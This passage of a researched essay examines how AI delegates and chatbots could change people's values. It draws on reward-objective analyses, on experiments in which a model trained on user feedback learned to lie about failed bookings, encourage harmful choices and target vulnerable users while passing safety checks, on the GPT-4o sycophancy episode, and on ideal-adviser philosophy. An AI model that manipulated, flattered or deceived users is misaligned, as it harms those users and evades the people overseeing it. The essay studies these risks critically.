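
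Another example from Carroll and colleagues makes it harder to argue that nothing has gone wrong because the converted Bob is happier. A system can put a person into a state of mind in which they score everything 20 points higher. In both states of mind, the person scores being left alone five points above being influenced. The best plan is still to influence them at every step except the last, because this keeps the scores high. People who think only felt satisfaction matters could accept this plan. On Sen's account, the person has lost effective power, because they would choose to be left alone in either state of mind and the system influences them anyway.

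The system may be able to change what people want without persuading them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game whose player comes to enjoy whichever task they do. A robot partner could block the plates until the player gives up and starts carrying onions, which offers more chances to score. Ruth's delegate could similarly fill her evenings with easily arranged activities until she likes those best.

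### Scoring by later or earlier wishes

Developers could instead ask people for a verdict at the end. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may have learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content and approves of how the assistant treated her, though she would have been horrified at the start. Scoring everything by a person's final wishes gives a system even more freedom to influence them than adding up scores moment by moment, because it ignores their earlier objections. This method would reward converting Bob even if the horizon were a single step.

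Scoring everything by a person's initial wishes protects Bob if he starts with his original outlook, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best plan is to keep him one. If he somehow gave up those beliefs, the system would convert him back against his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year might not help, because a locked-in Bob would ask to stay as he is. A delegate that judged everything by what Ruth wanted at 54 might likewise steer her away from friends who could change her mind.

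Scoring a system by a person's initial wishes can also reward it for changing those wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would make him unhappy. He hasn't pursued this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he became a poet, he would hate it. If the assistant is scored by his original ambition, its best plan is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him for as long as he lives, however miserable he becomes.

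### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. Six can reward influence that the person would have good reason to reject. Under the other two, the AI avoids such influence in Bob's and Derek's cases by doing nothing.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Does it reward influencing Bob? | Does it reward making Derek a poet? |
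|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Yes, if the horizon is longer than two steps | No |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Only if he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | No | Yes |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Only if he is already a conspiracy theorist | Yes |
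| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the developers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but θ must develop as it would have without the system | No | No |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | No | No |

The natural shifts objective allows for changes that people would go through anyway. It fails in Derek's case because he would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system still scores well by making him a poet.

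The myopic objective is meant to stop a system from planning to change anyone, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the reader's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it. It is also difficult to tell whether a system is short-sighted. Suppose a video recommender chooses each video by its predicted effect on total viewing time, and its developers keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, the recommender will end up acting like a system that plans far ahead.

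A longer horizon would discourage clickbait but make slower kinds of influence worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove the second effect for a simplified case in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return from the second to the first. If the changed person would give higher scores on average in the long run, then over a long enough horizon the best plan under real-time reward always includes changing them. This result matters more for a delegate that serves Ruth for ten years than for a chatbot that answers one question.

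If developers tried to avoid these problems by prioritizing what a person wants in the right state of mind, such as when Ruth is calm and well informed, somebody would have to decide which state that is. Derek's case also shows that pursuing what a person wants in one state of mind can push them out of that state.

The constrained objective removes influence by forbidding it. A delegate trained this way could do little that might change Ruth's mind, so it would make a poor tutor or therapist. ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is more permissive. It allows a policy only if every state of mind the person could reach would judge it at least as good as inaction:

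EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π, judged from θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that cannot be made better for one state of mind without being made worse for another. The original Bob would veto his conversion, so the system has to leave him alone.

ParetoUD does allow some influence. Taylor, another of Carroll and colleagues' characters, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all rank staying undecided last, so the system may push Taylor into either career. ParetoUD doesn't determine which one, because the cook would prefer cooking and the teacher would prefer teaching. If Ruth were torn between running a depot and training drivers, her delegate could pass this test while choosing which job she would come to prefer.

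Several of these objectives also depend on a clear idea of what would happen if the system did nothing, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge is hard to specify. Once Ruth has had a delegate for ten years, "doing nothing" could mean that her bills go unpaid tomorrow or that she never had a delegate.

### The same numbers for Diana

Carroll and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which will energise her, or leave her alone. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, even when she imagines being tired again. The scores and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case.

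Most people would want the system to respect Bob's original outlook. Many would favour Diana's energised outlook, though others would call the nudge paternalistic. If these are the right standards, a rule that uses only the mathematical structure will get at least one case wrong, because it must treat both alike.

Developers could add relevant facts that the model leaves out, such as that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false. But they would then have to decide which facts make a change acceptable, and they had hoped to use the formula to make that judgement. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could make it in advance for every situation an AI system might meet.

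A delegate that predicted Ruth perfectly would face the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the system knows how a person would judge everything in each state of mind and how each action would change that person. A more capable delegate could have that knowledge, but it still wouldn't settle which of Ruth's judgements should count.

### Tests of legitimate influence

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. A test of legitimacy can therefore fail by allowing illegitimate changes or by ruling out legitimate ones, and the obvious tests often do both.

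Asking for the person's agreement beforehand protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from nudging Diana and allows Derek's miserable career. Asking afterwards would catch Derek's case, but Alice and the converted Bob would both approve.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, sets a stricter test than later agreement alone. It counts a change of position as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents their values. This is a sensible way to sort conversations, but a very persuasive delegate could also guide Bob's reflection and leave him sincerely feeling that he has thought hard and found the truth.

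Requiring the principal's agreement both before and after a change blocks Bob's conversion and Derek's career, though it still blocks Diana's nudge. A delegate could also get around this requirement in small steps. Ruth might agree, before and after each step, to miss one cooperative meeting, then to miss most of them, then to sell her flat and move. She might have refused the first step if she had known where it would lead.

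Transparency would have helped when Ruth's delegate used stories about burnout to get her to leave the depot. But open influence can also be objectionable, since a delegate that told her its purpose every morning might wear her down. And some hidden influence is innocent, as when Ruth picks up a friend's taste in music without either of them noticing.

A ban on deception is too weak if it covers only false statements. A delegate could show its principal true stories about burnout while leaving out stories about people who regretted changing jobs. If the ban also counted one-sided selection as deception, it would need a standard of fair selection, because every delegate has to select what to show.

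*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) considers harm and motive in judging influence. It treats malign intent, or indifference to the interests of the person being influenced, as a sign that influence is impermissible, but adds that many cases are hard to classify and depend on context. Motive is a doubtful test of a trained system's influence, because the system may influence people as a side effect of pursuing something else.

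Pettit's account of freedom suggests testing whether Ruth could have noticed the change and stopped it. The secret campaign about burnout fails this test, and an evening class that she can leave passes. The test is too strict for some good changes, such as becoming a parent, which nobody can stop halfway. It may also be too lax when a delegate predicts her well, because the delegate could leave her free to stop the change, knowing that she wouldn't.

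None of these tests handles every case, but they are more useful together. The burnout campaign fails several of them because Ruth did not agree to it, did not know about it and saw only one side.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn tests of this sort into limits on training. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and argue that developers should govern influence because they can't avoid it. Under their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being but may use only policies that stay within certain limits. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values:

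Σ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε

D measures how strongly these layers recommend different actions at time t, given the person's state of mind θ and their circumstances and beliefs s. The factor γ can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the total conflict allowed. Another constraint limits how much the person, looking back at the end, would prefer a readily available alternative. Kanwal and Tran also want to cap how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs.

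This is an untested sketch, and somebody would still have to choose ε. Low conflict is also a questionable aim. If Ruth is deciding whether her mother should move in with her, she may need to feel torn for several weeks. A delegate that kept her conflict low might hurry her past the part of the decision that is most her own. The limit on regret has the same weakness as any test of whether the principal agrees afterwards, so the cap on influence is also needed. But a cap based only on how far someone's θ moves would treat Bob and Diana alike.

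### What models have learned in training

Carroll and colleagues' examples show what a score would reward, but not whether a real model would learn to exploit that score. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. They repeatedly retrained it on positive and negative ratings from simulated users, played by other language models, in four kinds of conversation.

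| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, talks to a chatbot therapist | Supporting the temptation | To encourage the user |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
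| A user asks about politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking conversations are closest to Ruth's situation. When the model couldn't give users the trip they wanted, it sometimes tried to make them want it less, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, the model learned to target vulnerable users even when they made up only 2% of users. It identified them from background details and behaved well with almost everyone else, so a company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes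 led to subtler manipulation.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users so that harmful behaviour would be rewarded, and they call the set-up with risky choices unrealistic. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can find and exploit weaknesses in users, but we can infer little from it about how common those weaknesses are in real people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) did find that chatbots shifted real people's moral judgements, and that the shifts persisted for 14 days.

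OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. The episode shows that training on approval can make a model more flattering, but not that the model had learned to change what people wanted.

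OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should discourage flattery that people tire of, but by Carroll and colleagues' reasoning, it could also make slow influence more rewarding if people are satisfied with what they have become. A more capable delegate would have more ways to influence Ruth slowly, and she would find them harder to notice.

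All of this can happen even if a company only wants satisfied users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences towards its own objectives while appearing to serve them. If Meta trained Muse to increase the company's cut of transactions, the agent could meet that goal by making Ruth fonder of shopping, and Meta could then truthfully say that Muse bought only what she wanted.

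## What studies find about AI changing people's values and judgement

Williams and colleagues simulated their users, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 look at real people. Most of these studies are about chatbots that people turn to for advice or comfort, and the longest experiment lasted four weeks. A delegate would talk to Ruth about the same things, but for much longer and with the power to act on her answers.

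### Handing judgement to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* analyses about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. It distinguishes three ways a conversation can undermine people. They may come to believe something false, make a value judgement that doesn't reflect their own values, or act against those values. Suppose Ruth asks about a quarrel with her sister. Claude could wrongly agree that her sister lied, convince her that winning matters more than reconciling, or write an angry message that she sends without meaning it.

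A Claude model rated the conversations on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rates for severe cases.

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
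| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle reached the moderate or severe level for at least one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software.

These figures measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values and so rarely shows whether an action went against them. The paper compares this to doctors' power over patients. Doctors control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their own health. Every patient is subject to this power, but it harms them only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their interests. The ratings are also rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human rater's in over 95% of test cases,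 but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

The scale would be a poor way to judge delegates, because it would give Valdman's perfect experts the same rating as a swindler. If Ruth's delegate ran her finances, medical care and correspondence, it would probably reach the severe level for actions just by doing its job.

Some conversations did contain evidence of harm. Claude wrote romantic messages for people, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. People appeared to send the messages word for word and come back for more. In a group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. They said things like "it wasn't me" and that they should have listened to their intuition.

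About 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that people had acted against their own values, and about 1 in 2,100 showed signs that they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell Claude. Anthropic stresses that these people were not passive, since they kept asking Claude what to say and seldom objected to the answers. They could also read each message before sending it, whereas Ruth would never see most of the messages her delegate sends.

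### What people approve of

Claude's users can rate a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, value judgements or actions each had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell well below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, but stayed above average when they had taken on false beliefs. Ratings therefore reflected some of the regret, but not the mistakes people never discovered. People who leave ratings may not be typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer.

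A company that trained directly on these ratings could teach a model to take over people's judgement, for the reasons Carroll and colleagues give. Companies often train instead on scores from a preference model, which learns from people's choices to predict which response they would prefer. *Who's in Charge?* tests one that favours helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers invented 360 prompts that would tempt a chatbot to take over people's judgement, had Claude write 32 responses to each, and checked which ones the preference model scored highest. Choosing by its scores made the responses that took over neither much more nor much less common, so this preference model would not correct the problem, though it would not make it much worse, as the raw ratings might.

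Experiments confirm that people can prefer a chatbot that leaves them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Half the chatbots were sycophantic, meaning they endorsed whatever the person had done. On seven-point scales, people who talked to these were about one point more convinced afterwards that they had been right, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. They also rated the answers 9% higher, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

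The effects were two to three times as large when 804 other people judged written cases. But that experiment compared flattery with answers that sided with the people who thought the user was wrong, so the gap includes the effect of criticism. The sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did in 2025. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined in newer models but has not disappeared.

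Letting people choose their chatbot may not help. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When they had to pick one to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Ruth might likewise leave a frank delegate for a flattering one, so competition may not keep delegates loyal in the way Krier hopes.

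### Influence without persuasion

A chatbot told to stay neutral may also shift people's values. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the present one. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each piece of advice. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbot to act as a thinking partner, without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

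The questionnaire describes people with various values and asks how similar the respondent is to each, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues first subtracted each person's average rating, to allow for people who rate everything highly. They then calculated how far the person favoured personal values over social ones:

(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

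Openness covers independence and novelty, and self-enhancement covers success and power. Conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Each value's weight matches the number of questions on it, and a score of zero means someone gives both sides equal weight.

Compared with people who only read the summary, those who chatted moved towards personal values by 0.31 to 0.43 points, depending on the chatbot. The effect size d, which divides a difference by the standard deviation of people's scores, was 0.37 to 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average person who chatted scored above about 69% of the comparison group. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, and people's raw ratings of concern for others barely fell. By the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the difference had almost vanished (−0.06 to +0.08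 points).

An effect that fades this quickly can still matter if someone decides before it fades. If Ruth discussed the hospital job with her delegate and accepted it on the spot, her ambition might influence her decision more than it would have the next morning. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone decided differently, because Rahman and colleagues did not score which option people recommended. The chats also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

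People's advice contained words and ideas from their own chats with AI, but the advice did not become detectably more alike across the group. Someone who checked only for growing similarity would have missed the AI's influence.

Deliberate persuasion may have longer effects. Rahman and colleagues contrast their result with *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, in which Teng and colleagues found a two-week shift in moral judgements after people spent five minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Neutral chats produced no change. The comparison is only suggestive, because Teng and colleagues measured verdicts on moral questions instead of general values, and their neutral chats were about an unrelated topic. A brief shift in values evidently doesn't require persuasion, but these two experiments can't establish whether a lasting one does.

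### Changes over weeks

Over a longer period, ordinary conversation with AI can change whom people want to confide in. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. At the start and end, participants said whether they would choose to talk about personal issues with AI and, separately, with a person.

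| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People with non-personal topics hardly changed, so a month of using AI did not shift this preference unless the conversations became personal. Most people in every group still said they would choose a person. The trial measured what people said they would do, not whom they actually turned to. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled met the conditions for the final analysis.

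Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which 944 people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. They then texted for five minutes with one or the other, chosen at random. AI got better ratings than strangers only from people who had initially preferred AI. But whatever their initial preference, people who texted with AI were more likely to choose AI for next time than people who texted with a stranger (70.1% versus 45.5% overall).

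Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people more willing to choose it again. But about 68% of the people who talked to AI had preferred it beforehand, and that share hardly changed. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%, perhaps because they found the stranger less judgemental than they had expected. The questions asked before and after differed slightly, but most of the gap between the groups seems to come from the conversations with people. This is encouraging because it suggests that human company can weaken a preference for AI. It also means that a delegate could strengthen that preference just by being available when a person's friends are busy.

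A change like this may be reasonable. People who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, which is a good reason to use it more. A change that comes from flattery is harder to defend. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks.

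People who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral chatbot (d = 0.19). They were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (d = 0.20). However, the two groups spent about as much time with other people (d = −0.03), and the study found no significant effect on intellectual humility (d = 0.01) or on how well understood people felt by others (d = −0.08). In a separate experiment, people did not blame the other person in a conflict more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after one with a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had found that sycophantic chatbots made people surer they were right, but they asked a different question and their comparison chatbot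 was not strictly neutral.

Unlike these chatbots, Ruth's delegate would know her well. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial with 992 people, tested whether such knowledge matters. On five consecutive days, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes getting advice on their relationships from a chatbot. One version remembered nothing from day to day, a second remembered the earlier conversations, and a third had a summary of the person's answers to a long questionnaire.

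With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot (d = 0.19) and found it more useful and competent, whichever version they had. Personalisation made no detectable difference to closeness, regret about what people had shared, or how many impossible suggestions they accepted in a final test. People with the remembering version accepted more of the plausible suggestions (d = 0.17), but this result was exploratory and may be due to chance.

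On the first day, people were less inclined to take advice from either personalised version than from the non-personalised one (d = −0.35 and −0.41). The version with memory had nothing to remember yet, so its different instructions probably explain its result. By the end, people who had used the questionnaire version were more comfortable asking human experts for advice than people who had used the non-personalised version (d = 0.29). So a chatbot that knows more about someone doesn't necessarily draw them away from other people. The trial had no group without AI, so changes shared by all three groups may partly reflect people getting used to the study.

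All three of these longer trials took their final measurements when the conversations ended. They show that some effects build up or persist during regular use, but not whether those effects would continue after people stopped using the AI.

### Whether people notice

People who regretted their scripted messages noticed that something was wrong only after sending them. Most of those who adopted false beliefs never showed regret.

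Smaller changes are probably harder to notice. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people rated their chatbot on seven measures, including quality, intelligence and trustworthiness, but no rating reliably predicted whose values had shifted. Teng and colleagues' participants liked the persuasive chatbot about as much as the neutral one and found it no more convincing. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details people revealed grew fastest among those whose chatbot remembered them, but this group did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did.

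This evidence is indirect, because someone could notice a chatbot's influence and like it anyway, and people can reveal many details without saying anything intimate. Still, it suggests that asking Ruth whether she is happy with her delegate would be a poor way to find out whether it had changed her. It would be better to ask her the same questions about her values over several years and compare her answers, though this wouldn't show what had caused any change.

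### Decades with one delegate

Among people who discussed personal topics with ChatGPT every day, the share who would choose AI for such conversations rose by 11.6 percentage points in 28 days. At that rate, all of them would choose it within another five months. The rise must slow at some point, but the trial can't show at what level, so we can't estimate the effects of thirty years by multiplying those of one month.

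Temporary effects are just as hard to predict. If Ruth talked to her delegate before every important decision, a shift that wore off within an hour would still be present each time she decided. But she might also get used to the delegate's habits and learn to discount them.

The weak effects of personalisation are little reassurance about a delegate like Ruth's. Akbulut and colleagues' chatbots had only a questionnaire or a few days of conversation to go on, and were told not to speculate about anything the person hadn't told them. Ruth's delegate would have thirty years of messages, purchases and medical records, and would be far better at drawing conclusions from them. It could also decide which invitations she saw and how her evenings were filled. However, *Who's in Charge?* suggests that an assistant that remembers a person's values could be less likely to distort them. For instance,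 it could remind Ruth at 70 of what she had cared about at 54.

Even with a complete record, it would be hard to tell which changes in a person's values the delegate had caused. Most people's values change somewhat between 54 and 84, as parents die, children leave and health declines. Experiments account for this by comparing people who used a chatbot with similar people who didn't, but people without a delegate will be hard to find if almost everyone has one. Researchers could start now by recording volunteers' values and randomly choosing some of them to get a delegate later than the rest. Those who waited would still have friends, employers and doctors with delegates, so the comparison would miss any influence that reached them through other people.

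## Acting on what a person would want after reflection

A delegate that follows Ruth's current wishes will also follow any it has accidentally given her. It could instead follow her reflective wish, which is what she would want if she were fully informed and had thought carefully. If she had grown fond of shopping only because her delegate kept showing her sales, a better-informed Ruth might notice this and want her old habits back. But as Carroll and colleagues pointed out, somebody has to decide which state of mind should count. Philosophers who write about ideal advisers have tried hardest to describe that state of mind.

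### The adviser who knows everything

The best-known version comes from Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines A+, a version of a person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, knows everything about A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no mistakes about how to achieve an aim. Railton holds that what is good for A is whatever A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position.

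The last condition prevents a mistake about what Ruth needs. A+ already understands pensions and so doesn't want to read a guide to them, but Ruth may badly need one. A theory that gave Ruth whatever A+ wanted for A+ would leave her without the guide. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) calls this kind of error the conditional fallacy and explains that Railton designed the theory to avoid it by making A+ an adviser.

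Railton imagines people knowing more and reasoning better, but does not directly remove any of their desires. Because reasons in his theory depend on a person's own ends, he does not expect one kind of life to suit everyone. The theory covers only what is good for a person, not who may act on it. For example, Ruth's doctor may know that Ruth should stop smoking without being entitled to take her cigarettes.

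### Yudkowsky's procedure

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky turned a similar idea into a goal for a superintelligent AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his volition, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose if they were better informed, and the informed person may differ from the actual one much more than in Fred's case.

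Yudkowsky wanted the AI to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity and act where they strongly agree. He rejected extrapolating each person's wishes separately first, partly because programmers would then have to choose permanent rules for how individuals affect one another, and get them right. That worry is serious for a system that shapes the whole future, but less so for one person's delegate, which acts under laws that people can change. Most of the steps of extrapolation can be applied to one person.

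Suppose Ruth's sister asks to borrow $20,000 to open a café, and Ruth's delegate tries to work out whether she would lend it after reflection. It first has to settle which of her desires to count. Yudkowsky puts this step early so that a person can exclude desires they don't want to influence the result. Ruth might want her love for her sister to count, but not her wish to look generous in front of their relatives.

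The delegate then gives the simulated Ruth more facts, such as the café's rent, her sister's business record and what losing the money would do to her pension. Next it gives her more time and ability to think. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. Ruth might similarly realise that she could guarantee the café's rent instead of lending the full amount.

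Another step removes a person's flaws, as measured against the kind of person they wish to be. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and claims to be protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. He would be horrified by his plan if the hatred faded, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Ruth is ashamed of distrusting her sister with money, so her delegate might remove the distrust when working out what she wants.

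Yudkowsky also objects to extrapolating who someone would become alone "in a padded cell". The delegate would therefore have to simulate Ruth's sister and son as well, so that it could simulate her conversations with them.

Yudkowsky doesn't set a time at which reflection ends, but he offers three rough measures of whether to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. At a short distance, Ruth would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. As distance grows, Yudkowsky wants advice in favor of an action to lose weight much faster than a warning against one. If the result is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the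 matter pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess, whereas Ruth's delegate could ask her.

### Two orders of reflection

The answer may depend on the order of the steps. Suppose Ruth weighs loyalty to her sister at +6, the risk to her retirement at −3, and distrust at −5, where positive numbers favour lending the money. The total is −2, so she would refuse. The delegate knows that her sister hid the losses of an earlier business. Ruth doesn't know this, and it counts for −2. The delegate also removes any feeling that Ruth is ashamed of.

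| Stage | Flaws removed first | Facts added first |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −2 | −2 |
| First step | Her distrust goes: +3 | She learns about the losses and is no longer ashamed of her distrust: −4 |
| Second step | She learns about the losses: +1 | She has no shameful feeling left to remove: −4 |
| Reflective wish | Lend the money | Refuse |

The delegate uses the same facts and the same rule both times. Repeating the steps may not help either, because each Ruth would approve of the order of steps that produced her. The trusting Ruth could attribute the hidden losses to embarrassment and not want her distrust back, while the wary Ruth sees no reason to give hers up.

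A developer could require the simulated reflection to start with the facts, which is sensible because people are sometimes ashamed of feelings that the facts justify. But the order of the facts can also affect the conclusion. If Ruth hears about the hidden losses first, she may read her sister's business plan more suspiciously. A delegate that could simulate her reflection in a thousand ways might find one that supported the answer it preferred. Tests of legitimate influence therefore matter inside the simulation too, where the real Ruth could not object.

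### Comparing lives from one viewpoint

David Sobel's "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994) casts doubt on whether a single adviser could compare all the lives open to a person. A fully informed adviser would have to know what each life is like from the inside. One of Sobel's examples is the life of an Amish person who does not know what other options society offers. An adviser who has experienced those options can't find out first-hand what that ignorance is like. The adviser could try the lives one after another, but memories of the earlier ones would change the later ones. Erasing the memories between lives and restoring them at the end would leave the adviser with many conflicting impressions and no obvious way to weigh them.

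Connie Rosati made a related attack in 1995. In a review, Norlin (1995) describes her target as the view that people's good is what they would want if they fully understood, in thought and imagination, the different ways their lives could go. Rosati argues that people with different characters appreciate different things, so no one person could fully appreciate every life. An adviser with enough traits to appreciate them all might have so little in common with Ruth that she would have no reason to listen.

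Rosati also objects that such theories identify people with their current motives, even though their ideals can conflict with those motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals can be counted among their motives. If Ruth wants to become more patient, her adviser can take that into account. This answers the objection about ideals but leaves the problem of comparing a convent with a bus depot unsolved.

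A delegate rarely has to compare every possible life. It can choose between two pension funds without knowing what it is like to grow up Amish. Sobel's and Rosati's objections matter more for decisions about a career or a marriage, and Raz would want Ruth to make at least some of those herself anyway.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that even a well-informed version of oneself has final authority. Carlsmith imagines becoming a being with a galaxy-sized brain. The being's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. It insists that this is far better than a world of happy puppies but can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. It may have discovered something precious, or its values may have gone badly wrong.

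To tell what a person would want after reflection, one would need to know the right way to reflect. If people's present attitudes determine the right way, those attitudes can never be mistaken about it. If their idealised attitudes determine it, the argument is circular, because idealised attitudes are the ones people would reach by reflecting in the right way. Even brainwashing can produce someone who approves of the brainwashing. Reflection also has no obvious stopping point. If ten copies of Carlsmith thought for a thousand years, a hundred copies could always check their work. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and can treat their imagined selves as advisers whom they are free to ignore.

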